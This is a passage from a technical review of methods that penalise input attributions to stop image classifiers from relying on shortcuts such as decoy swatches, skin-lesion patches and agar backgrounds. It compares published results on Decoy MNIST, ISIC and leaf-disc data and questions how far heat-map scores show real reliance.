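| Ross and colleagues | 4 × 4 swatch in a random corner, random shade in the test | Fully connected, hidden layers of 50 and 30 | 55 | about 96 |
| Rieger and colleagues | Grey swatch in a random corner | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 4 × 4 swatch in a random corner, random shade in the test | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 78.9 | 98.8 |
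| Heo and colleagues | Decoy fills half the image and points to a wrong digit in the test | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 15.1 | 72.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 swatch in a random corner, permuted in the test | Two-layer convolutional | sharp drop | no visible drop |
| *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* | Small swatch in a random corner, random shade in the test | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 63.9 | 92.2 |

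Even papers with nearly the same setup report different baselines. Rieger and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both used corner swatches and a network with 20 and then 50 convolutional channels, yet ordinary training scored 60.1% in the first paper and 78.9% in the second. RRR reached about 99% in both, so it looks twice as effective in the first paper if measured by points gained.

Network depth also matters. In the 2025 experiments, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 sometimes had 40% higher accuracy on the worst digit than RRR and IBP-Ex, for example when the network had three layers. With one hidden layer, as in the table above, RRR was only four points behind them.

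The choice of test explains little of the gap between 72.5% on half-image decoys and 98.8% on small swatches, because randomising the half-image decoys, instead of always pointing them to a wrong digit, could have raised RRR's score by at most 10 points.

Size explains more. Suppose the penalty has reduced the sum of squared slopes over the decoy to $P$, spread evenly over $k$ pixels. Each slope is then $\sqrt{P/k}$. Changing the shade of the whole decoy by $\Delta$ changes the output, to a first approximation, by

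$$k\,\Delta\sqrt{P/k} = \Delta\sqrt{kP}.$$

A small swatch has 16 pixels and half a digit image has 392, so at the same penalty value, a change of shade can affect the output about five times as much when it covers half the image. To limit the effect equally well, training would have to reduce the penalty value by a factor of about 25, and a penalty weighted heavily enough to do that can also make the model less sensitive to the handwriting.

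Position probably matters too. Rieger and colleagues note that the original swatches always lie in the corners and don't overlap with anything else. The four corners make up 64 of the 784 pixels and are otherwise almost always black, so a fully connected network can set all its weights from those pixels to zero and lose almost no useful information. Its output then doesn't change with the swatch on any input, so it can't form a staircase that is flat only at the training examples. Weight decay also pushes those weights toward zero, because they are of little use for reading digits.

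This solution doesn't work for the half-image decoys, because the decoy and the digit swap sides, so every pixel belongs to the decoy in some images and to the handwriting in others. The network has to detect which half contains the decoy before it can ignore it. This requires a more complicated function, which can be flat at the training images but still change between them. Training on half-image decoys that stay on one side would show how much of the difficulty comes from the decoy's size and how much from its changing position.

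## Models that pass the decoy test while other attribution methods still mark the decoy

On the small-swatch version of Decoy MNIST, RRR networks are as accurate as networks trained without swatches, and their input gradients barely highlight the swatch. But when Friedrich and colleagues applied other attribution methods to these networks in 2023, some of the maps still marked the swatch. Either the networks still depend on the swatch in a way that doesn't lower their accuracy, or these methods mark it whether or not a network uses it.

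### The wrong-reason score

Friedrich and colleagues had introduced a measure for this in their 2022 typology. The wrong-reason score is the share of the decoy's area that an attribution map marks:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{1}[\tilde a_i > \alpha]}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for decoy pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ after negative values are set to zero and the rest are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the pixel's value exceeds $\alpha$, the mean pixel value over all the maps for the test set. The reported figure is an average over the test images that contain a decoy.

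The score counts the pixels that stand out but doesn't measure by how much. A score of zero means that no swatch pixel is above average, but the network may still respond to the swatch. If a network's responses to the swatch and to the handwriting both shrank a hundredfold, the score would stay the same. According to the typology, a low score also doesn't show that a model uses the right features.

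### Scores on the decoy digits

The table gives mean wrong-reason scores over five runs, next to accuracy on random swatches.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
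| CDEP | 97.1 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

(The typology gives 11.9 for HINT's input gradients, with the same standard deviation, so one of the two figures is probably a typing error.)

RRR and the Grad-CAM penalty each do best on the scores they penalise, which the typology describes as overfitting to the attribution method. But RRR also cuts the Grad-CAM score by two-thirds and the LIME score by almost half, though it penalises neither.

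RRR's wrong-reason score is zero with both input gradients and integrated gradients. The zero for integrated gradients is more informative because that method can detect steps in the model's output at inputs away from the image. A zero still doesn't rule out such steps, because positive and negative slopes can cancel and the score discards negative values.

Friedrich and colleagues then penalised several methods at once. Adding the Grad-CAM penalty to RRR reduced the Grad-CAM score from 13.3% to 3.1%, but accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.1%. When they also added RBR, the scores were 0.0% for both gradient methods, 3.5% for Grad-CAM and 27.9% for LIME, and accuracy was 98.3%. Across all 16 combinations they tried on the digits, including some with HINT or counterexamples, the LIME score stayed between 27.3% and 33.1%. Accuracy did not improve as the maps became cleaner, but it had little room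 to, since RRR alone had already reached 98.8%.

The attribution scores are a poor measure of how often the swatch changes a prediction. The HINT network's maps mark the swatch about as much as the ordinary network's, and its Grad-CAM score is higher. But if both networks are as good at recognizing digits as one trained without decoys, the reliance formula implies that the ordinary network follows the swatch on 22% of test digits and the HINT network on 2.5%.

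The opposite mismatch occurs on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. RRR recovers all the lost accuracy and HINT recovers none, but their Grad-CAM scores are close, at 24.2% and 27.8%. Their LIME scores are much further apart, at 27.4% and 51.4%. LIME scores also put the five most accurate methods on this dataset in order of their accuracy. They therefore seem to carry some information about reliance on the decoy, although they never get near zero.

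CDEP's accuracy appears to depend little on its maps. Friedrich and colleagues tested it with deliberately useless masks, which covered neither the digit nor the swatch, and it still gained 17.8 points over ordinary training, compared with 18.2 with correct masks. RRR gained 3.3 points with useless masks, 1.0 with empty ones and 19.9 with correct ones. In this experiment, at least, RRR's improvement came from masks that marked the swatch.

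### Two readings of the same maps

The argument that some dependence remains has four steps:

1. An attribution method marks the swatch only if the network's output depends on it.
2. Grad-CAM and LIME mark the swatch in RRR networks.
3. The output of these networks therefore still depends on the swatch.
4. Accuracy doesn't fall because the dependence is too weak to change the predicted digit when the handwriting is clear.

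Step 4 is plausible, especially for LIME, which often tests the swatch while part of the digit is hidden, when a weak cue can matter. Hiding the swatch is also a large change, and RRR doesn't directly control how the model responds to large changes. Step 1 is much more doubtful.

The argument that the maps merely respond to a visible object goes like this:

1. Random swatches don't lower accuracy, so they seldom change the predicted digit.
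2. Attribution methods can mark objects that a network doesn't use.
3. Grad-CAM and LIME mark the swatch no more in RRR networks than they would in a network that ignores it.
4. The marks are therefore no evidence of dependence.

The evidence for step 2 is good here, but step 3 requires a measurement that Friedrich and colleagues didn't report. In their 2023 paper, they describe the penalised models as still relying on wrong reasons, but they also write that the remaining scores raise doubts about the reliability of attribution methods.

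### Marks on things a network does not use

Grad-CAM is too coarse to isolate a 4 by 4 swatch in this network. If the network uses the usual 2 by 2 pooling, its last convolutional layer produces 8 by 8 maps, and each cell responds to a 14 by 14 pixel area. The corner cell, which largely determines the swatch's score, therefore covers a quarter of the image and can respond to the handwriting in that area.

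Grad-CAM has a second weakness, which finer maps wouldn't fix. It gives each feature map a single weight, so a feature that matters in the middle of the image also raises the score when it appears in a corner that later layers ignore. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) analyses a small convolutional network whose final layer has no connection to the lower half of the feature maps. It proves that with more than 20 filters and random initial weights, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least a positive constant times the norm of the image patch there. On average, then, any patch that isn't black gets a positive score, even in the half that can't affect the output.

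The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer after the convolutions. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a larger network on ImageNet, built so that the bottom 24% of each image could not affect its output. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 87.0% of images, and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the area it could not use. For the same reason, Grad-CAM could mark a swatch that an RRR network ignores.

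LIME's wrong-reason score may partly reflect how the score is calculated. If a map were pure noise, with scores drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, setting negative values to zero would give a mean of 0.40 standard deviations, and 34.5% of the scores would exceed it. A swatch that had no effect would then get a wrong-reason score of about 35%, close to the 32.1% for RRR. This is only a rough guide because real maps also contain high scores on the handwriting, which raise the mean and so lower the score that noise alone would produce.

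Gradient methods can also mark a decoy that the model doesn't rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested models on hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They classed a model as normal if adding a text tag to images switched fewer than 10% of its predictions to the class associated with the tag, and as reliant on the tag if it switched more than 85%. They then compared each model's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical.

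For dogs, the input-gradient maps scored 0.76 in normal models and 0.71 in models that relied on the tag. Across three datasets and four methods (input gradients, a smoothed version, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 in normal models and from 0.47 to 0.88 in models that relied on a shortcut. Some of this similarity may come from the blank areas that the maps share with the ideal one. A model can also count as normal while still depending weakly on the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME.

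*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports false marks in a setting closer to the decoy digits. Each image stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 and an uninformative pattern, with either one on top at random. Blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, yet the input gradients marked both the digit and the pattern. When the digit was always on top, they marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images. This could affect maps of the half-image decoys, which swap sides with the digit, but not maps of the corner swatches, because handwriting almost never reaches the corners.

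### Salience and usefulness

The broadest evidence for the visible-object reading comes from Clark and colleagues' 2026 watermark experiments. They applied five attribution methods to their three sets of networks, using the same photographs of cats and dogs with and without the watermark. They then divided the mean attribution per pixel in the watermark area by the mean per pixel over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the watermark area has the same mean attribution as the image overall.

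With integrated gradients and watermarked dogs, this ratio was 1.80 for networks that had learned the shortcut, 1.64 for networks trained with the watermark equally often on both animals, and 2.31 for networks trained without it. Without the watermark, the ratio was between 1.04 and 1.20 for all three groups. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether a network had trained with the informative or the uninformative watermark explained only 2% to 3%.

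Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mainly follows salience (how much something stands out in the image) rather than what the network has learned. The raw pixel values, used as an attribution map without any network, also gave the watermark a ratio of about 1.4. When they inverted the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, three of the five methods no longer favoured the watermark, and two of those gave it less attribution than the same area got without the watermark. Part of the effect in integrated gradients comes from its formula, which multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a pixel with a higher value gets more attribution for the same slope.

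Their results make it risky to infer a shortcut from one heat map, but they don't show that networks ignore whatever they were not trained to use. An unfamiliar watermark lowered accuracy, so it affected the output. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks are a fairer comparison, but even they may have needed the marked pixels. The watermark was translucent and could cover part of the animal, whereas a swatch in a black corner covers nothing useful.

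Integrated gradients gave the bright swatch a wrong-reason score of 41.3% after ordinary training and 0.0% after RRR. The swatches were equally visible in both cases, so salience alone can't explain the drop. Grad-CAM and LIME still mark the swatch after RRR, but Clark and colleagues tested neither these methods nor penalised networks. Their study therefore supports only by analogy the interpretation that the two methods mark the swatch because it is a visible object.

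### The missing comparison

The obvious test is to show swatches to a network trained without them and calculate its wrong-reason scores. If the scores were near 13% for Grad-CAM and 32% for LIME, the marks in RRR networks would not be evidence that those networks depend on the swatch. Much lower scores would suggest that RRR networks still respond somewhat to the swatch despite the penalty. Friedrich and colleagues had a network trained without swatches, but the typology and the 2023 paper report only its accuracy, not its wrong-reason scores. No later replication appears to have reported them either.

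That network would be an imperfect control because it might give unfamiliar swatches inflated scores. In the watermark experiments, attribution was highest when the mark was new to the network. A network trained on swatches of random shade would avoid this problem, because it would have seen swatches in training but they would not have helped it predict the label.

The closest existing substitute is the network trained on counterexamples without an attribution penalty. Its scores of 14.7% for Grad-CAM and 36.9% for LIME are slightly higher than RRR's, as expected if the visible-object reading is correct. But it was also trained on the original images, so it may still rely partly on the shade.

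Two other checks need no new training. The first compares LIME's scores for the swatch with its scores for the three empty corners of the same image. If they are equally high, LIME is marking noise. The second fades the handwriting step by step, repaints the swatch in every shade and records the predicted probabilities. If the model depends weakly on the swatch in a way that clear handwriting normally hides, the probabilities should change with the shade, whatever the attribution maps look like.

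## Skin-lesion images with coloured patches

On the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, attribution penalties make networks better at recognising benign moles without a patch and worse at recognising cancers. Much of the improvement could come from the networks predicting cancer less often overall, so it is weak evidence that they have stopped using the patch. In the most direct test, researchers painted the patches out of the same photographs, and average accuracy on them fell by 17 to 37 percentage points.

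### The photographs and their masks

Rieger and colleagues selected the photographs that the later patch experiments use. The selection has 21,654 photographs with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign photographs contain a patch, and none of the malignant ones do. Nauta and colleagues' counts come from a slightly different selection.

The patches come from a study of moles in children, according to *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025). Melanoma is rare in children, which would explain why no patch appears beside a melanoma. Because the patched photographs come from that study, they may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the patient's age or the camera.

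Rieger and colleagues generated the masks automatically, using a standard algorithm, SLIC, to divide each photograph into segments of similar colour. A patch usually forms its own segment. They then computed each segment's average colour and kept the segments that differed strongly from typical white skin. They filtered in several rounds because some patches stand out by hue and others by saturation. This rule could miss a patch close to skin colour, and it might mark darker skin as a patch.

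### F1 and AUC in the CDEP study

Rieger and colleagues started from a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its fully connected layers, giving the two classes equal weight in the loss. They measured F1 and AUC (also called AUROC), averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUC, patch-free images | F1, patch-free images | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
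| Ordinary, on patch-free images only | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but the AUC on patch-free images is almost useless for detecting reliance on the patch. As in the watermark experiments, a cue that is missing from every test image shifts all of a network's outputs together and leaves their ranking, which determines AUC, almost unchanged. CDEP's AUC of 0.89 therefore mostly reflects how well it classifies the lesions. F1 depends on the threshold for predicting cancer, so it can reveal such a shift, unless each network was scored at its own best threshold.

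On the full test set, the network that never saw a patch in training has the same AUC as the ordinary network, even though the patch predicts the label there as it did in training and using it should help. CDEP does slightly better than both, which Rieger and colleagues take as a sign that CDEP generalises better to all examples. Giving up a reliable cue shouldn't raise accuracy where the cue still works, so CDEP's penalty probably helped in some other way too.

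### Accuracy by group

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for benign moles without a patch, benign moles with one, and cancers. Their network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers and was not pretrained. The table gives means over three runs, in per cent. The last column was calculated for this report from the second and fourth.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Mean of the two patch-free groups |
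|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the runs, rose from 55.9% with ordinary training to 60.2% with RRR, 60.9% with CDEP and 67.5% with PGD-Ex and RRR combined. But RRR was 11 points more accurate than ordinary training on unpatched benign moles and 16 points less accurate on cancers. Averaged over the two groups without patches, RRR and CDEP did slightly worse than ordinary training. PGD-Ex with RRR did 2.2 points better, a small difference compared with the standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.6 points in those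 groups.

### Predicting cancer less often

Raising the threshold for predicting cancer has the same effect on these groups without retraining. The network then correctly classifies more benign moles but misses more cancers. If it was initially more accurate on cancers, its worst-group accuracy rises until its accuracy on the two groups is equal.

It's possible to estimate how far this would go. Suppose that the cancer scores of the two patch-free groups follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

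$$d = \Phi^{-1}(0.559) + \Phi^{-1}(0.796) \approx 0.98$$

for the ordinary network, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the centres would give an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$, or 68.7%, in both groups. That is above the worst-group accuracy of every method in the experiment. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.78 for RRR, 0.90 for CDEP and 1.05 for PGD-Ex with RRR. Only the last separates patch-free cancers from patch-free moles better than ordinary training does.

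However, a network that stopped using the patch would also predict cancer less often on patch-free photographs. Cancers make up about 19% of these photographs but only 10.5% of the whole collection, so a network that uses the patch can treat its absence as evidence of cancer. Since half of the benign photographs have a patch, a network that ignores it should give a patch-free photograph half the odds of cancer that a network using the patch would. With the same bell curves, halving the odds would change the ordinary network's accuracy to about 80% on unpatched benign moles and 55% on cancers. Its worst-group accuracy would be no higher than before, even though it no longer used the shortcut.

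Removing the shortcut completely would shift predictions on patch-free photographs towards "benign", but so would a change of threshold. Heo and colleagues interpret the smaller difference between unpatched moles and cancers as a sign that the model depends less on the patch, but these two groups alone aren't enough to tell whether it does.

Their tuning results give another reason for doubt. With seven search steps, PGD-Ex gave stable results on these photographs whether each masked pixel could change by up to 0.03 or up to 5. On the half-image decoy digits, the size of the allowed change had a very large effect. If the gain on skin lesions came from learning to ignore large changes to the patch, a limit of 0.03 should have been too small to produce it.

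### Whether patched moles are easier

Every method except group DRO still classified at least 97.8% of patched moles correctly, more than the ordinary network did, although a network that ignored the patch should treat them like any other moles. The difference in accuracy between patched and unpatched moles shrank from 40.6 points with ordinary training to 31.9 with RRR and 26.8 with CDEP, but accuracy on patched moles had almost no room to rise. Measured in standard deviations of the same bell curves, the difference was about 1.7 with both ordinary training and CDEP, and 1.9 with RRR.

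Heo and colleagues reply that patched moles may be easier to classify even for a network that doesn't use the patch, because they appear at a smaller scale. The CDEP study provides some support for this. It included a network trained without patched photographs, which therefore couldn't have learned that patches mean benign. Adding the patched photographs, all of them benign, to the test set lowered this network's F1 from 0.59 to 0.58. F1 ignores benign photographs that are classified correctly, so adding benign photographs can lower it only through false alarms. If the threshold was the same in both cases, the network misclassified about 1% of patched moles as cancer, and no more than 3% after allowing for rounding.

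But an unfamiliar patch may itself make a network more likely to predict "benign". Nauta and colleagues' second classifier, retrained with the patches painted out, also missed many more cancers when they pasted patches beside the lesions. The group DRO result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that patched moles are easier to classify. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, so it should have done little to reward use of the patch. The network trained this way scored 63.2% on patched moles, lower than on unpatched ones, although the standard deviation was 14.8 points.

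### Painting the patches out

Heo and colleagues tested three of their networks on photographs and on edited copies of them, replacing each patch with its mean value so that it would resemble the surrounding skin. Both versions show the same mole, so the comparison isn't affected by some moles being easier to classify than others.

| Training | Patched moles, original (%) | Same moles, patch replaced (%) | Moles that never had a patch (%) |
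|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 | 65.4 ± 5.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 | 68.4 ± 3.4 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 | 66.6 ± 3.1 |

Without their patches, the moles were no easier for the PGD-Ex network to classify than moles that never had patches. For the two IBP-Ex networks, replacing the patch removed a little over half of their advantage on patched moles. The remainder could be due to scale or to other features of the children's photographs. The robustly trained networks responded to losing the patch roughly as much as an ordinary classifier did in a separate experiment, where Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the patches. The reply that patched moles are easier to classify even without the patch therefore seems about half right.

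The results are too noisy to rank the methods. With three runs, a standard deviation of 17 points gives a standard error of about 10 points on the mean, so the 19-point difference between PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex could easily be chance. Results are missing for ordinary training, RRR alone, CDEP, and PGD-Ex with RRR, which had the best worst-group accuracy. Results with and without an attribution penalty (RRR) are reported only for IBP-Ex. Accuracy fell by about 17 points in both cases, so there is no sign that RRR reduced dependence on the patches, although the noise could hide a modest effect.

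Filling a patch with a flat colour does not remove all trace of it. The drop in accuracy understates the network's dependence on the patch if the network can still detect the outline, and overstates it if the fill looks like part of a large lesion.

Heo and colleagues attribute the larger fall for PGD-Ex to its search, which can miss the most damaging change, whereas IBP-Ex covers every change within the limit. The masks may also contribute. Only photographs with patches have masks, and all of them are benign. Robust training alters the patch but keeps the label "benign", so it never penalises a network for predicting benign because something unusual fills that area. The network has to stop using this rule only if the search turns the patch into something like plain skin.

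The error that matters most in a clinic is classifying a melanoma as benign because the photograph contains a coloured patch. Penzel and Denzler test for this error by pasting patches onto melanoma photographs. Painting patches out of benign photographs doesn't test for it. Their general method changes one property of an image in small steps, records the network's output at each step and averages the absolute slopes, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. A shuffling test then checks whether the pattern could be due to chance.

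Even this score can be similar for networks that behave differently. On an example from a cat-and-dog task, the influence of fur colour scored 0.0099 for an unbiased network and about 0.011 for two networks trained on biased data, but changing the fur colour flipped only the biased networks' predictions. A patch test on penalised networks should therefore report how many melanomas switch to a "benign" prediction, as well as the average slope.

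### Why CDEP and RRR seem to swap places

CDEP beat RRR by 0.14 in AUC on patch-free photographs in its own paper, whereas Heo and colleagues write that it failed to surpass RRR. Their figures don't clearly support a reversal. CDEP has the slightly higher worst-group accuracy, 60.9% against 60.2%, and only the average over groups favours RRR, by 76.4% to 73.4%. CDEP's three group accuracies actually average 77.7%, so either the 73.4% or one of the group figures is probably wrong. (The IBP-Ex figures have a similar mismatch, 78.2% against a reported 75.1%.)

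RRR's large disadvantage did disappear, however. Heo and colleagues point to the different metrics and the pretrained VGG16 as explanations; they left out VGG16 to keep the comparison between methods fair. Tuning probably mattered as well. The CDEP study tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10,000 for CDEP, but memory limits prevented a proper search for RRR. Heo and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for each method but also tuned weight decay for RRR, which gave it sixteen possible combinations, compared with four for CDEP. In both studies, the method with more tuning also had the better overall results.

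### The 2025 re-run

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* repeated the patch experiment with a smaller network of three convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Training | Average over groups (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| RRR on smoothed gradients | 86.2 | 64.6 ± 10.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 82.8 | 69.6 ± 11.7 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 83.3 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
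| Rand-R4 | 87.3 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

The paper doesn't give accuracies for the three groups separately, but they can be partly worked out from the averages. If the ordinary network scored 51.7% on its worst group and 82.0% on average, the other two groups averaged 97.2%, and neither can have been below 94.4%. The worst group is almost certainly one of the two without patches. The bell-curve calculation then puts those two groups at least 1.63 standard deviations apart, so a better threshold would bring both to about 79% or more. The best result in the table, Rand-R4's 78.2%, is no higher than that. It may still reflect real progress, but showing this would require the group accuracies or an edited test set.

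The same calculation gives a discouraging result for RRR, whose worst group improved by 11 points while the average of the other two groups fell from 97.2% to 77.3%.

The paper's explanation is that RRR made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. The ratio of gradient fragility in the masked region to that in the core region fell only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.84. But small gradients alone don't show that the network ignored the patch. The network still had 63% accuracy on its worst group, so it was clearly responding to something in the photographs.

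### Rulers, skin markings and an invisible signal

Patches are one of several shortcuts in skin photographs. Rulers are another, because doctors often add one for scale when they have diagnosed cancer. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of photographs of cancerous lesions and 5% of photographs of benign ones. Heat maps from both the ordinary network and the CDEP network highlighted the rulers. CDEP's training did not discourage this, because the masks covered only patches.

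Recent audits have found other shortcuts besides the coloured patches. *CAMEO* (2026) lists rulers, dark image borders and background skin tone among the cues that skin classifiers exploit. It also cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier trained on photographs with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. A mask that covers only the patch leaves all this other information available to the classifier.

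Large multimodal models, which take both text and images, also use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that one such model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, treated blue and purple skin markings as a sign of malignancy. Dermatologists draw these marks on lesions they plan to biopsy. The paper confirmed the finding by adding markings to generated images of plain skin, an intervention that doesn't rely on attribution.

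Many newer experiments use ISIC 2019, a different collection from the one with patches in half of its benign images. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits networks for shortcuts, counts only 184 annotated band-aids and 260 rulers among the 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019. Because natural artefacts are so rare there, the paper also inserted artificial ones. It varied how strongly one of them correlated with the label, to test whether the audit could track a network's growing reliance on it.

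In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) mask the band-aids, rulers and skin markers in ISIC 2019 with little human labour. They find the direction in the network's activations that represents the artefact, rank photographs by how strongly they activate it, and have a person check the top of the list. An attribution method then produces a heat map of the artefact's location in each photograph, and a threshold turns the heat map into a mask. They report that the whole procedure reduces shortcut use and makes networks more robust. Errors in the attribution method carry over to the masks, so training does not penalise the network for using a ruler that the heat map misses.

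Dreyer and colleagues tested RRR and RR-ClArC on ISIC 2019 with a shortcut that no mask can isolate. They hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values across the whole image, where people can hardly see it. In training, only photographs from one class carried the message. The table gives accuracy on clean test photographs and then accuracy when every test photograph carries the message.

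| Network | Ordinary (%) | RRR (%) | RR-ClArC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

The RRR mask had to cover the entire photograph, so the penalty couldn't treat the lesion differently from the rest of the image. RRR reduced the accuracy loss caused by the message by between 18% and 32%. RR-ClArC, which penalises only the direction that represents the message, reduced it by 58% on VGG16, 71% on ResNet-18 and 85% on EfficientNet-B0. On EfficientNet-B0, part of that reduction came from a 5.5-point drop in clean accuracy. After RR-ClArC, the message still lowered the VGG16 network's accuracy by 17 points, so training had weakened this shortcut without removing it.

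## Plant leaves and chest radiographs

In the leaf and radiograph datasets, the shortcut can lie anywhere outside the leaf or the lungs, so the mask covers far more of the image than a skin patch does. Training with such masks reduces leaf classifiers' reliance on the background but doesn't eliminate it. On radiographs from hospitals not included in the training data, RRR improved the detection of tuberculosis but not of COVID-19. Cleaner heat maps did not reliably predict which networks would do better.

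### Leaf discs on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores, later punched discs 2 cm wide out of the leaves, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. Discs from untreated plants were the healthy controls. A camera recorded each disc on up to five consecutive days, producing 2,410 images, of which 1,906 showed inoculated leaves. Only about half of the inoculated discs had visible spots.

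The camera measured many narrow bands of light, from violet to near infrared. One network received this full spectrum, and another received only three bands, which approximate a colour photograph. All images of the same disc went into the same set, either training or validation, so the networks couldn't score well by memorising individual leaves. The full-spectrum network reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, and the colour network 89%.

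Schramowski and colleagues thought a score of 99% was suspiciously high for such a hard task, so they looked at Grad-CAM maps. The full-spectrum network's maps highlighted the leaf for healthy discs but the agar for inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The light reflected by the agar also differed between healthy and inoculated discs, which is further evidence that the network was using the agar as a shortcut.

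A plant biologist then marked the whole background as irrelevant, and Schramowski and colleagues retrained the networks with the penalty

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}.$$

This is RRR with two changes. The constant $c_k$ reweights the classes because the dataset is unbalanced, and the gradient is with respect to $h$, the output of the last convolutional layer, instead of the pixels. As with other penalties on late layers, the mask can miss some information about the agar, here in entries of $h$ over the rim of the leaf.

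Correction lowered the full-spectrum network's balanced accuracy from 99% to 95%, and its maps moved onto the leaf, often onto the spots. But Schramowski and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at these maps, so the maps are not independent evidence that the correction worked. For the colour network, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable maps in all five cross-validation runs. They suggest that the full-spectrum network could switch to tissue differences at wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images don't record. If so, the penalty failed on the colour network because it had no good alternative to the agar.

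### Painting over the agar

Every disc lay on agar in the same laboratory, so the dataset had no images that broke the link between agar and disease. Field photographs would also differ in lighting, scale and much else, so a drop in accuracy on them wouldn't isolate the effect of the agar. Schramowski and colleagues instead replaced everything outside the leaf in the test images with a uniform colour, either the average of the training backgrounds or the average of whole training images, leaf included. The table gives the full-spectrum network's balanced accuracy.

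| Background in the test images | Ordinary (%) | RRR on the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Average background colour | 81 | 87 |
| Average colour of whole images | 50 | 82 |

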